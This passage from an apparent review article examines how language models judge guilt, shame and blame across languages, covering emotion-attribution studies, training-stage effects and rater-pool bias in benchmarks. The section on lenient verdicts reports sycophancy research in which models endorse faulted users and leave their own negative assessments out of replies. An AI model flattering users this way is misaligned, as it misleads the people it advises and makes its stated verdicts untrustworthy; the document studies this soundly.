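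GPT-3 showed no consistent pattern. Whether an emotion was more probable in English or Japanese depended more on the situation than on the emotion. The model is now several generations old, so this result is mainly of historical interest.

The comparison was also difficult to interpret. A language with many ways to express pride divides the probability among them, so any one sentence looks less likely. It would have been fairer to compare the two emotions within each language first:

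$$D_L = \log P_L(\text{proud}) - \log P_L(\text{ashamed})$$

In an invented example, a language model assigns "I feel proud" a probability of 4% in English and "I feel ashamed" 1%, and the Japanese equivalents 0.4% and 0.2%. Both emotions are less likely in Japanese, but pride is four times as likely as shame in English and only twice as likely in Japanese, which is the expected difference. This ratio is still an imperfect measure, because one of the Japanese words might be rarer in everyday speech.

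Havaldar and colleagues also examined embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words and sentences. In two multilingual models, "I am proud" was slightly more positive in English than in Japanese, and "I am ashamed" was slightly more negative, as they had predicted. They had also predicted that pride would be more intense in English, but it was not, and they considered the results inconclusive.

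In a third test, eight volunteers, two for each of four languages, rated how natural and culturally appropriate GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers were to 19 questions about feelings. For Chinese and Japanese, they rated the answers less appropriate when the question was in the local language than when it was in English and named the country. One question was about confronting a friend in the friend's home. Answering in English as someone living in Japan, GPT-4 described feeling nervous, but in Japanese it described a fun and exciting experience. The Japanese question used the word *taiketsu*, which can mean a contest, so GPT-4 may have interpreted the question as being about a game. If so, the answer reflects a poor translation rather than ignorance of Japanese manners.

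### The person who feels and the person who interprets

People describe their feelings to readers from other countries, who may interpret them differently. Turdubaeva and Lee (2026), in *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution*, therefore varied the nationality of both the person who had the experience and the person interpreting it. The experiences came from a survey of students from 37 countries, who recalled situations in which they had felt joy, fear, anger, sadness, disgust, shame or guilt. Scherer and Wallbott (1994) describe the survey in *Evidence for universality and cultural variation of differential emotion response patterning*. Turdubaeva and Lee used English translations of 50 situations per emotion from each of 15 countries, 5,250 in all.

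Six models from 2024 read every situation 15 times, each time in the persona of someone from a different country, and named the main emotion that person would feel. An answer counted as correct if it matched the emotion the original student recalled. With seven emotions to choose from, random guessing would be right about 14% of the time.

The models were right in 62% to 76% of cases, depending on the model and persona. The persona made little difference. GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 72% to 75% across the 15 personas, but it varied more by the country the situation came from, from 62% for China to 80% for Austria and Malawi. A Chinese persona raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the Chinese situations to 67% but lowered that of Mistral and Qwen. Matching the persona to the writer's country therefore did not reliably help.

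The models confused guilt and shame more often than any other pair of emotions. The table shows how many situations of each kind they recognised and their F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | Guilt recognised | Shame recognised | F1 for guilt | F1 for shame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 55% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83% | 49% | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 70% | 65% | 0.71 | 0.65 |
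| Mistral 7B | 69% | 32% | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52% | 53% | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47% | 79% | 0.59 | 0.61 |

F1 combines recall (R), the share of an emotion's situations that the model recognised, with precision (P), the share of its answers naming that emotion that were correct:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

These figures also limit how often a model could have confused guilt with shame. For every 100 guilt situations, GPT-4o recognised 81. Only 70% of its "guilt" answers were correct, so it must have answered "guilt" about 116 times, 35 of them wrongly. At most, all 35 wrong answers were about shame, so it mistook no more than 35% of the shame situations for guilt. By the same calculation, it mistook at most 17% of the guilt situations for shame. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the limits are 13% for mistaking shame for guilt and 53% for mistaking guilt for shame.

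Claude answered "shame" about 2.7 times as often as "guilt", while GPT-4o answered "guilt" about 1.6 times as often as "shame". Both models come from American companies, so the developer's country doesn't explain the difference. A researcher who tested only one of them could easily mistake a pattern specific to that model for a cultural tendency.

In the Chinese situations, GPT-4o sometimes replaced shame with guilt and sometimes guilt with shame. One student had felt ashamed of failing an exam through laziness. GPT-4o answered "guilt" as an American, Australian, Dutch or Indian person, and "shame" as a Bulgarian. Turdubaeva and Lee see the answer "guilt" as replacing concern about how one looks to others with a sense of individual responsibility. But another student had felt guilty about saying something inappropriate in public, and GPT-4o answered "shame" as all five personas, which a general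 bias towards Western individual responsibility can't explain.

The scoring counts some reasonable answers as errors because it compares the emotion predicted for a persona with what a student had felt. One Chinese student was angry that South Korea had won more gold medals than China. The answer for all five personas was "joy", which was scored as wrong, though an Australian has little reason to be angry about the result. The two emotions should match only if people in both countries react alike. The scores are therefore most informative when the persona and the student come from the same country, and even then one student's feeling may be unusual.

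Turdubaeva and Lee also did not measure how well people do at the task. The descriptions are often a single short sentence, and an event can cause both guilt and shame. One survey respondent left the question about guilt unanswered because they saw very little difference between the two. Turdubaeva and Lee removed such replies and those that only referred to another emotion ("The same as in shame"). If people also often mistake shame for guilt in these descriptions, a model's errors may occur only because the text leaves the emotion unclear.

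They also report that the models gave Chinese personas a larger share of "shame" answers and recognised guilt more accurately for individualist societies. This fits Benedict's theory, but the review of human studies found no such consistent link. The models may have learned the theory rather than how people in those countries feel.

### Why the overall F1 scores are so low

Turdubaeva and Lee also give an overall F1 score for each persona. The scores are low, ranging from 0.22 to 0.31 for GPT-4o and from 0.04 to 0.08 for Claude, although Claude was correct about two-thirds of the time. They attribute the gap between F1 and accuracy to systematic biases in how the models assign emotions.

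A more likely cause is the way the score treats answers outside the list. The models often gave answers such as "regret" or "embarrassment" despite the instruction to choose one of the seven emotions. An overall F1 score usually averages the scores for every label that appears, and a label that is never correct scores zero. GPT-4o averaged 0.74 on the seven listed emotions but also used 22 others. Averaging over all 29 gives:

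$$\frac{7 \times 0.74 + 22 \times 0}{29} \approx 0.18$$

Each persona probably used only some of the extra labels, which would explain why its score was a little higher than this. Claude often added other text to its answers. If each new wording counted as another label, its average would fall further.

A further test supports this explanation. When Turdubaeva and Lee used a fixed format that allowed only the seven emotions, precision and recall rose but accuracy hardly changed. The low overall scores are therefore weak evidence of whether models understand guilt and shame. The scores for each emotion are more useful. Models did worse on guilt and shame than on joy, for which every model scored at least 0.92.

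### Feeling guilty and being guilty

When a model predicts that the bookkeeper's mother will feel guilty, the prediction is about her emotions, so she can confirm or deny it. Her feelings can't settle whether a verdict that she is guilty is right, because that verdict is about her conduct. Like the lorry driver who hit a child, she can feel guilty without being at fault, so an accurate prediction that she will feel guilty is compatible with a verdict that she did nothing wrong.

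A model's prediction of how guilty she would feel can also change independently of how much it blames her. For example, it may predict more guilt in Korean than in English but blame her equally in both languages. A researcher who asked only how guilty she would feel could then report a difference in blame that doesn't exist. Asking whether she *should* feel guilty doesn't solve the problem, for the same reason that Lee and Holyoak's question about the grandson didn't measure blame.

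Someone who asks a model for advice usually receives a judgment, even if the conversation is about feelings. Suppose the mother writes that she can't stop thinking about what her son did, and the model replies that she has nothing to feel guilty about. The reply clears her of blame, but it also assumes that guilt is what troubles her. If she already knows she did nothing wrong and is dreading her neighbours' questions, the reassurance won't help much, and she needs advice about facing the neighbours. A model that mistakes shame for guilt can therefore give poor advice even when its verdict is correct.

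### Apology and self-blame

The distinction matters for apologies too. Guilt can lead people to confess, apologise and repair the harm, according to *A Theory of Guilt Appeals*, whereas shame tends to make them withdraw. A model that interprets the mother's feeling as guilt might suggest a letter of apology to the clients. If she is ashamed, she may find writing it humiliating, or she may welcome it as a way to restore the family's reputation. Which reaction is more likely could vary between societies.

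An apology isn't always an admission of fault. A model that apologises more in Japanese than in English may be following a convention about what relatives or leaders owe, or just writing more politely.

None of these studies of emotion tested apologies. A test could have a model draft the mother's letter in several languages. Native speakers would record separately whether she expresses sorrow, admits wrongdoing, offers repayment or asks for forgiveness. If the Korean letter expresses more sorrow than the others but admits no more wrongdoing, the model has changed how it apologises without assigning her more blame. Korean readers would also need to judge whether a mother in her position would send such a letter.

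Models also apologise for their mistakes and say they were at fault. This is a form of self-blame, but it doesn't show that they feel guilt. Researchers could still compare how readily a model accepts fault in different languages. They would need to include cases where the user made the mistake, because a model that apologises whenever someone complains isn't judging who was at fault.

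## What comes from the training text and what from post-training

If a model blames the bookkeeper's mother more in Korean than in English, the difference could come from the text it was first trained on or from the post-training that made it an assistant. Researchers have compared the two stages for moral concepts, judgments of intention and political opinions, but apparently not for blame in more than one language. Any explanation of such differences therefore has to rely on results from related topics.

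### How each stage could produce a difference

Korean news reports and novels may show parents apologising for a grown child's crime more often than English ones. If so, a model trained on both would be more likely to have the mother apologise when continuing a Korean story than an English one, and the same pattern could affect its verdicts. The models' unreliable answers in Hindi suggest that the amount of text also matters.

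Post-training could remove such a difference or create one. If nearly all the example answers say that relatives are not to blame, the model may learn to say so in every language. But if most of the examples are in English, this training may only partly carry over to Korean.

Researchers can separate these possibilities by giving the same test to a base model and its post-trained version. The table shows invented ratings of the mother's blame, from 0 to 10.

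| | English | Korean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Post-trained, first possible result | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Post-trained, second possible result | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Post-trained, third possible result | 1 | 3 | 2 |

In the first result, post-training made the model more lenient in both languages and left the gap unchanged. In the second, it removed the gap. In the third, it made the model more lenient only in English, which doubled the gap. Someone who tested only the finished model could not tell how much of a gap existed before post-training.

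The comparison is harder in practice because a base model asked for a rating may write another question instead. If its ratings are close to random, the English and Korean averages will both fall near the middle of the scale, and the gap will vanish even if the text taught the model to treat mothers differently. A gap that first appears after post-training may therefore have existed earlier without the test detecting it.

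### Tracing answers to the training text

Farid and colleagues searched the public training data of OLMo 2 32B for the sources of the model's moral answers, using a tool that finds where exact phrases from an answer appear in that data. They traced 26,382 answers in English, 6,072 Chinese answers to CMoralEval, and 970 answers to the UniMoral dilemmas in the five other languages.

About 3.1% of the tokens in the English answers matched the training text word for word, and the overlap was similarly low in the other languages. Correct and incorrect answers matched the training text to about the same extent, and most matches were in the middle of the reasoning rather than in the verdict. The model was evidently not copying verdicts from web pages.

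One large web crawl supplied more than 90% of the matching documents for English answers, between 72% and 78% for Arabic, Hindi and Spanish, about 51% for Chinese and 18% for Russian. Most of the web pages were in the same language as the answer. For English, Chinese, Hindi and Russian, they also came mostly from the corresponding part of the world. For Arabic and Hindi answers, however, most of the ten most frequently matched web pages were in English.

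Farid and colleagues conclude that similar moral reasoning can come from different texts, but their evidence combines two models. Utilitarian reasoning came first in five of the six languages for the largest Qwen3.5 model, while the source texts are those of OLMo 2. OLMo 2 also learned mainly from English, so its Russian and Hindi answers may depend more on English text than the matching documents suggest.

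As Farid and colleagues acknowledge, a match between an answer and a document doesn't show that the document caused the judgment. Russian answers will match Russian documents even if the model learned its moral views from English, because a Russian phrase will hardly ever appear in an English document. Many matches are probably stock phrases that thousands of documents share. For example, a much larger share of the matches for Chinese answers than for English ones came from a collection of computer code, which is unlikely to have taught the model about family duty. A text can also influence an answer without sharing a phrase with it. A thousand Korean news stories about apologising parents could teach a model a pattern that it expresses in other words.

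The method can't separate the effects of the two stages of training either. For English answers, 96.4% of the matching documents came from pretraining and 2.8% from post-training. But there is so much more pretraining text that it would supply most of the matches whichever stage had shaped the verdicts. To establish cause, researchers would have to retrain the model without certain documents and see whether its verdicts changed.

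### Moral concepts in base models

Another approach is to examine a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. Yu, Yi and colleagues (*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, 2026) did this for seven base models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and their post-trained versions. They gave each model about 200 short scenarios for each of five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. To find a direction in the activations associated with loyalty, for example, they averaged the activations for scenarios about disloyalty and subtracted the average for other scenarios, such as breaches of convention. They then checked whether Reddit posts that people had labelled as about loyalty lay further along this direction than comparison posts.

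The labelled posts lay further along in all 35 combinations of base model and concern, but only by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations, so the two groups still overlapped heavily. Post-training had no consistent effect on this separation. It increased the separation for care in Llama 3.1 8B (by 0.35) and for sanctity in Mistral 7B (by 0.25), reduced it for all five concerns in Qwen2.5 7B, and barely changed it in Llama 3.1 70B.

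Yu and colleagues also added these directions to the activations while the models answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 cases the answers shifted steadily as expected, which indicates that the models can use this information when they make moral judgments. Post-training made Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B more sensitive to this intervention and the Qwen models two to four times less sensitive.

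The base models had therefore already learned to distinguish stories about loyalty from stories about care. This falls well short of a notion of blame, because a model can recognize that the bookkeeper's case involves loyalty to family without judging a mother who kept quiet about the theft. The scenarios and posts were in English, so the study doesn't show whether Korean text teaches a different idea of loyalty.

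### Side effects and intention

Evidence for the role of post-training comes from judgments about whether someone acted intentionally, which are closer to blame. People call a bad side effect intentional more readily than a good one, even if the person cared equally little about both. This is the Knobe effect, named after the philosopher Joshua Knobe. Suppose Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. Many people will say that he killed them intentionally. Fewer would say that he saved babies intentionally if he had known the gadget would save them and cared just as little.

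Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested base and post-trained versions of three models on 80 scenarios of this kind. Half had bad side effects and half had good ones. The models rated how intentional each side effect was from 0 to 10, and the researchers ran the whole set 283 times per model. The measure of the effect is the difference between the two average ratings:

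$$\Delta = \mu_{\text{bad}} - \mu_{\text{good}}$$

| | Bad side effects | Good side effects | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 5.59 | 5.35 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 3.61 | 3.55 | 0.06 |
| Mistral 7B, post-trained | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 4.76 | 4.25 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 2 9B, post-trained | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
| People | 7.62 | 4.47 | 3.15 |

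The human figures are only a rough guide because they come from an earlier study in which 22 people judged 20 of the scenarios. The effect also appeared after post-training in models of other sizes, rising from −0.05 to 1.70 in Llama 3.2 1B, from −0.09 to 3.08 in Gemma 2 2B, and from 0.39 to 6.07 in Gemma 2 27B, which is nearly twice the human figure.

The base models' ratings should be read with caution because their averages lie between about 3.5 and 5.6, near the middle of the scale, where haphazard answers would also fall. Raimondi and colleagues suggest that the pretraining text probably contains the human asymmetry and that post-training amplifies it by encouraging consistent judgments. They also found that the base models' activations at the end of the prompt hardly differed between good and bad side effects, so the problem wasn't only in how these models write down a number.

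To find where the effect arises, the researchers ran the same story through the base and post-trained versions of a model and copied the base version's activations at one layer into the post-trained version. Copying activations at the most effective layer reduced Δ to 0.00 in Llama and Mistral and to 0.03 in Gemma. Average scores on four general tests fell by less than two percentage points, though Mistral's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 0.56 to 0.46.

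This experiment supports the conclusion that post-training matters, but it is weaker evidence for Raimondi and colleagues' claim that the bias sits in a few specific layers. The activations at a layer carry the results of all the layers before it. Copying in the base model's activations at layer 15 therefore discards everything the post-trained model computed in its first 15 layers. The result shows that the later layers can't produce the effect without that earlier computation.

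The models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, and the study doesn't separate the effect of training on example answers from that of preference training. The scenarios were in English, so it's unclear whether a model that learned the asymmetry in post-training would show it more weakly or just as strongly in Korean.

### Exchanging the example answers

A different experiment suggests a larger role for the base model. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied 32 biases in judgment and decision-making, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate. They trained two base models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, on each of two sets of example answers, repeating each combination three times. If the biases came from the base model, they should be more alike in models that share a base than in models that share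 examples, and the reverse if they came from the examples.

The models' biases mostly followed the base model. A score from −1 to 1 is higher when models resemble their own group more than the other group. It was 0.10 when models were grouped by base model and 0.03 when they were grouped by the example answers they were trained on. Even 0.10 is low, so models with the same base still differed a good deal in their biases. Versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other people had trained showed the same pattern.

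OLMo and T5 also differ in design, so the base model's influence doesn't come only from its training text. Still, the result is compatible with the study of side effects. Post-training may bring out a bias whose strength depends partly on what the base model has learned. Gemma 2 9B fits this account because it had the largest effect of the three main models both before and after post-training, but three models are too few to establish it.

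Researchers could extend this experiment across languages by training one copy of a base model on example answers written by Koreans and another on answers written by Americans. They could then measure how far each copy's verdicts moved in Korean and English.

### Example answers and preferences

Within post-training, example answers seem to shape a model's opinions more than preferences between answers do. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families and tracked their answers to 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

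The WildChat dataset consists of real conversations with GPT-3.5, and 72% of its relevant answers were neutral. The Alpaca dataset is synthetic, and 67% of its relevant answers were supportive. After training on WildChat, the smaller Llama model's average probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. After training on Alpaca, its probability of giving a supportive answer rose by 15 points. The people who compiled these datasets wanted to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them views on immigration.

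Preference training on two widely used datasets then changed the answers less, though on some topics the change was larger than the minimal one Bhatia and colleagues describe. On climate change, the probability of a supportive answer rose by 1, 20 or 27 points depending on the training method, and the two larger increases exceed the change Alpaca produced in answers on immigration.

The researchers attribute this to the datasets, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually take a similar position and differ in style or length. To test this explanation, they built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. Training on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, raised support for immigration by 53 points in a model that already leaned that way. When the preferred answers went against the model's leaning, DPO moved it only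 part of the way. Another method, which penalises departures from the earlier model, hardly changed anything.

The same would apply to blame. Suppose Korean reviewers compare two answers about the bookkeeper's parents, and both say the parents are not to blame. The reviewers can choose the more tactful answer, but their choice carries no information about whether the parents share the blame. Getting preference data from different people may therefore do little unless the answers they compare differ on who is to blame.

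In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (October 2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues studied what happens when the training data favours one side. They took American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagree. They used some of the questions for training, with 25 rewordings of each, and held back the rest. They made 11 training sets in which the first group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100%, and trained three base models on them using five sequences of methods.

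They measured each model's leaning by the number of its answers that matched each group's majority, n₁ and n₂:

$$\text{Agreement} = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}$$

In an invented example, one of two groups supplies 70% of the training answers. After training, the model matches that group on 80 questions, the other group on 15 and neither on 5. Leaving out those 5, its agreement score with the first group is 80/95, or 0.84. Since this is higher than 0.70, training has amplified the imbalance.

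All the models amplified the imbalance on the questions that training had covered. The pattern remained when Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities, so a model always giving its likeliest answer doesn't fully explain it. The amplification was weaker when the models reasoned before answering. The models also moved towards the larger group on questions held back from training, but that shift was smaller and levelled off once one group supplied more than about 70% of the answers.

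One-sided examples about a few offences could affect a model's verdicts on offences that no example mentions. But learned judgments of blame could spread less than learned political opinions. American political opinions tend to come in bundles, so a model can infer a Republican's view on one question from his view on another. Views about whether a mother is responsible for her son's actions may not predict views about whether a new director is responsible for his firm's.

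A second round of training on example answers, split about evenly between the groups, removed the leaning from every model tested. When the leaning was extreme, DPO needed a clear majority of answers from the opposing group to remove it. Some training sequences that included reinforcement learning couldn't restore balance with any mix of answers.

Opinions also passed from one model to another. Liu and colleagues had models with opposite political or religious leanings answer questions about mathematics, general knowledge and common sense, then trained smaller models on those answers. The smaller models' opinions differed in the same direction as those of the models that supplied the answers, although the training data contained no opinion questions. If judgments of blame spread in this way, a Korean developer's model could pick them up from an American model's answers to mathematics questions,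 and the developer's nationality would be a poor guide to the model's notion of fault.

Post-training doesn't always move models away from local opinion. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger or instruction-tuned models often matched countries' answers to moral survey questions better than other models did. Llama 2 70B was an exception, and its answers ran opposite to people's. A model that matches such surveys better may not also match local verdicts about particular people.

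### Why verdicts are lenient

Nearly all the models that Li and colleagues tested were more lenient than the Reddit forum, with gaps ranging from about 2 percentage points (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 39 (Nemotron Nano). One possible cause is sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users or agree with them, since the people telling the stories were asking for verdicts on themselves.

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) provides some direct evidence for this from a test of seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on posts from the same forum. The models first assessed the poster's conduct independently and then replied to the poster. Models that had found the conduct wrong often left that judgment out of their reply, so the replies weren't a reliable record of the models' earlier verdicts.

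Other studies found much the same bias. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that models too often endorsed the conduct of posters whom the forum had faulted, and that they endorsed 47% of a separate set of problematic actions. On *ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark of social flattery, Gemini did comparatively well but still cleared nearly one in five posters whom the forum had faulted.

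*ELEPHANT* also found that larger models were no less flattering than smaller ones, and suggested that post-training might be the reason. Researchers have usually blamed preference training in particular, because people tend to like answers that agree with them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) checked this by testing three small open models after each stage. The table gives their scores on questions from *ELEPHANT*. The scores combine how often a reply comforts the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing.

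| Model | Base | After example answers | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Nearly all of the increase had appeared by the end of training on example answers. But preference training may have contributed indirectly, because leading models that had already been through it wrote many of those answers. Which stage matters also depends on the kind of flattery. In a test where users objected to correct answers, the base models abandoned those answers more often than any of the later versions did.

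These scores mostly measure how a model treats the user, not whom it blames. A model can comfort the bookkeeper's mother and still blame her. So the results are good evidence that training on example answers makes a model more reassuring, but weaker evidence that it makes the model's verdicts more lenient.

Flattery is also unlikely to explain all of the leniency. Li and colleagues asked for a verdict in a fixed format rather than a reply to the poster, which should leave less room for tact, and most models were still more lenient than the forum. The forum may be harsher than the general public, because its users come there to pass judgment. Flattery can explain why models were more lenient in Chinese than in English only if they flatter more in Chinese. Yang and colleagues used only English benchmarks, so their results don't show whether models do.

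Changing the narrator would help to separate these causes. *ELEPHANT* contains 1,591 pairs of posts in which the second post retells the first from the other person's side. A model that finds neither narrator at fault favors whoever asks. Researchers could test models on such pairs in Chinese and English, along with a third-person version in which neither party is the user. If the Chinese and English verdicts converged in the third-person version, flattery would explain the extra leniency in Chinese better than a Chinese notion of fault would.

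### Separating the stages for blame

For English, the evidence supports a rough split between base models, which already register the moral concerns a story raises, and post-training, which strongly affects the judgments the finished model states. Nobody can yet separate the two influences for differences between languages. The greater leniency of reasoning in Chinese might come from Chinese training text, or from post-training that affected Chinese and English unequally. The second explanation is worth taking seriously because the models' overall severity changed more between languages than their moral priorities did. Post-training could have caused such a general change by teaching a reassuring manner more thoroughly in one language than in the other.

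The missing experiment would compare how base models and their post-trained versions assign blame in several languages. It could use the 12 versions of the bookkeeper's story that would test for family guilt. The best choice would be a model family that handles all the languages well, with a published version from each training stage, so that researchers could also separate the effects of training on example answers from those of preference training.

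To test the base models fairly, researchers could begin each prompt with a few worked examples whose blame ratings cover the whole scale, or compare the probabilities of "she is to blame" and "she is not to blame" as continuations. They should use the same method for the post-trained versions, since changing it could itself produce a difference in the results. They could then compare the models' verdicts with native speakers' ratings of the same stories to see whether each stage of training moved the verdicts towards local judgments or away from them.

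## Whose judgments serve as the standard in tests and training

A model's score on a test of moral judgment measures how closely it agrees with particular people. If researchers ask different people, or combine the same people's answers differently, the score can change even if the model's answers don't. When researchers train a model on people's judgments, the choice of people can also change the model's answers.

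### How a pool can hide a difference or create one

Suppose 100 raters decide whether the bookkeeper's family is "responsible" for the theft, in the sense of sharing the blame. Eighty come from a society where 30% of people blame the family, and 20 from one where 70% do. Then 24 + 14 = 38 raters blame the family, so the majority label is "not responsible".

A model that gives this answer matches the label but disagrees with 14 of the 20 raters from the second society. If it answered "responsible" in that society's language, it would agree with most people there but be marked wrong.

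The label also depends on how many raters come from each society:

| Raters from the first society | Raters from the second society | Pooled rate of blame | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 38% | Not responsible |
| 50 | 50 | 50% | None (a tie) |
| 20 | 80 | 62% | Responsible |

Recruiting 800 people from the first society and 200 from the second would only make the 38% more precise.

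The makeup of a pool can also make a cultural difference appear where none exists. Suppose that in both the United States and Korea, 30% of younger people and 70% of older people blame the family. If the American baseline comes from 80 younger and 20 older people, and the Korean one from 20 younger and 80 older people, 38% of the American pool and 62% of the Korean pool will blame the family. The difference in age would produce the whole 24-point gap, even though it would look like a Korean notion of family guilt.

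### Where the existing standards come from

The judges on the Reddit forum choose which stories to comment on, and many of them are probably American. Li and colleagues cite an estimate that 48% of visits to Reddit come from the United States and about 6% each from Britain and Canada. These figures cover the whole site, so the forum's own users may differ. The 53.6% baseline also depends on which posts the researchers kept after filtering.

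*CMoralEval* (Yu, Leng and colleagues, 2024), the source of the Chinese dilemmas, is closer to an answer key than to an opinion poll. Its scenes come from 833 episodes of a Chinese television programme about moral conduct, and from newspapers and academic papers. ChatGPT helped draft the scenes and answer options. Fifteen senior university students prepared the questions, and three experts reviewed them.

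Each question has one correct option. The wrong option must violate at least one of five principles: goodness, filial piety, ritual, diligence and innovation. A question went back for correction if a second student objected to it and an expert agreed. This makes the answer key consistent, but it also removes the disagreement that a poll would record. A model that gets a question wrong has departed from what 18 people took Chinese morality to require, and most Chinese people may or may not agree with them.

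For UniMoral, Kumar and Jurgens (2025, *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*) asked people for their own choices. They recruited up to 113 people per language through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They describe the participants by first language, and these participants came from many countries, so "Spanish" or "Arabic" in the results doesn't stand for one society.

The dilemmas in UniMoral began in English. A Llama model wrote variations on well-known psychological tests and rephrased posts from Reddit, including the forum that Li and colleagues used. Software then translated the dilemmas into the other five languages, and people checked the translations. Each language has its own judges, but the situations they judge come mostly from English-language psychology and Reddit.

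The raters were also not asked which action is right. They answered the question "Which action would you choose?"

Only three people judged each dilemma in each language, so the majority label can easily miss the majority view. If a share *p* of the population prefers one action, the probability that most of three randomly chosen raters prefer it is

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

When *p* is 0.6, this comes to 0.216 + 0.432, or about 0.65. On dilemmas that divide people 60 to 40, a model that always knew the true majority view would disagree with about 35% of the labels. This makes it harder to interpret Farid and colleagues' finding that models agreed with UniMoral's labels less in Russian and Spanish than in English. If Russian speakers were more divided than English speakers on these dilemmas, models would score lower in Russian even if they understood both groups equally well.

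Even a large group of judges can come mostly from two countries. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) had 550 people judge 2,262 requests for advice, with ten people per request. About 93% of the ratings came from Americans and English people. Average answers were similar across nationalities, but the study combines all other nationalities into one group, so it can't show how people in any one of those countries judge.

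In one case, a manager who fears layoffs as much as the team does asks whether to admit it. Ninety per cent of the raters' answers favoured hiding the fear, while Claude Sonnet 4 recommended admitting it. Taubenfeld and colleagues treat this as a departure from human consensus, but that consensus is largely American and English, and people in Lagos or Seoul might agree with the raters less, or even more.

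### Regions and moral values

The effect of a pool of raters is easier to measure when many groups judge the same material. In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries how offensive they found English social media comments. They grouped the countries into eight regions, and at least three people from each region rated each of the 4,554 comments.

Some comments divided the regions evenly. Majorities in the Arab, Indian, Latin American and North American groups found a remark about abortion, same-sex marriage and "God's law" offensive, while majorities in Western Europe, Oceania, sub-Saharan Africa and the Chinese-influenced part of East Asia did not. North America and Western Europe were on opposite sides, which doesn't fit a division between the West and everyone else. But examples like this are weak evidence, because one person can decide the majority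 in a group of three. If a coin toss decided each region's majority, 27% of comments would still split the regions four to four.

A better measure divides the agreement among a group's members by their agreement with outsiders. A ratio above 1 means that members agree more with one another than with outsiders. The ratio was significantly above 1 in six of the eight regions, ranging from 1.15 in Latin America and Oceania to 1.36 in sub-Saharan Africa. It was 1.04 in the Indian group and 1.00 in the East Asian one. However, agreement was low even within regions, between 0.09 and 0.14 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This is partly because Davani and colleagues chose half of the comments because they were likely to cause disagreement.

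They also gave the raters a questionnaire about six moral values, such as care, loyalty and purity, and sorted them into six groups with similar answers. One group had the highest ratio of all (1.46), another had the lowest (0.75), and the other four were close to 1. Shared values predicted shared judgments very well for one group but were generally less reliable than region, though a pool balanced by country may still be unbalanced in values.

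The raters all read English well, and Egyptians who do may judge differently from most Egyptians. The raters also judged offensiveness rather than blame, so the results show that the choice of raters can matter, but not how much it matters for judgments of fault.

### When a scoring habit looks like a culture

In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared six models with a pool of American raters and a pool of Chinese raters. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Llama 4 Scout, GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 and a small Qwen3 model. The models and the human raters scored 626 computer-generated images of food, fashion and buildings from 1 to 5 on questions that people in the two countries might answer differently. For example, Americans tend to associate convenience-store food with low quality, while people in mainland China may think of it as fresh and reliable.

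Each pool had only five members. Members of the same pool largely agreed with one another, but the two pools' average ratings were almost uncorrelated (−0.12).

The study uses two measures of a model's tilt. The first compares its average distance from each pool's ratings:

$$\Delta = \text{distance from US ratings} - \text{distance from Chinese ratings}$$

A positive Δ means the model is closer to the Chinese ratings. The second measure, T, gives the model's position between the two pools, from −1 at the Chinese average to +1 at the American one. Suppose the American pool rates a convenience-store lunch 2 on average, the Chinese pool rates it 4, and a model rates it 3.5. The model is 1.5 points from the Americans and 0.5 from the Chinese, so Δ is 1. Its rating is halfway from the midpoint to the Chinese average, so T is −0.5.

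Surveys of values usually find that models' answers resemble those of people in Western countries. Here the average Δ was 0.34, a tilt towards the Chinese pool. It came entirely from the Chinese images:

| Images | Distance from US ratings | Distance from Chinese ratings |
|---|---|---|
| American | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Chinese | 1.83 | 0.94 |

The developer's country made little difference. On the Chinese images, the American companies' models were also closer to the Chinese ratings (a distance of 1.00) than to the American ones (1.74).

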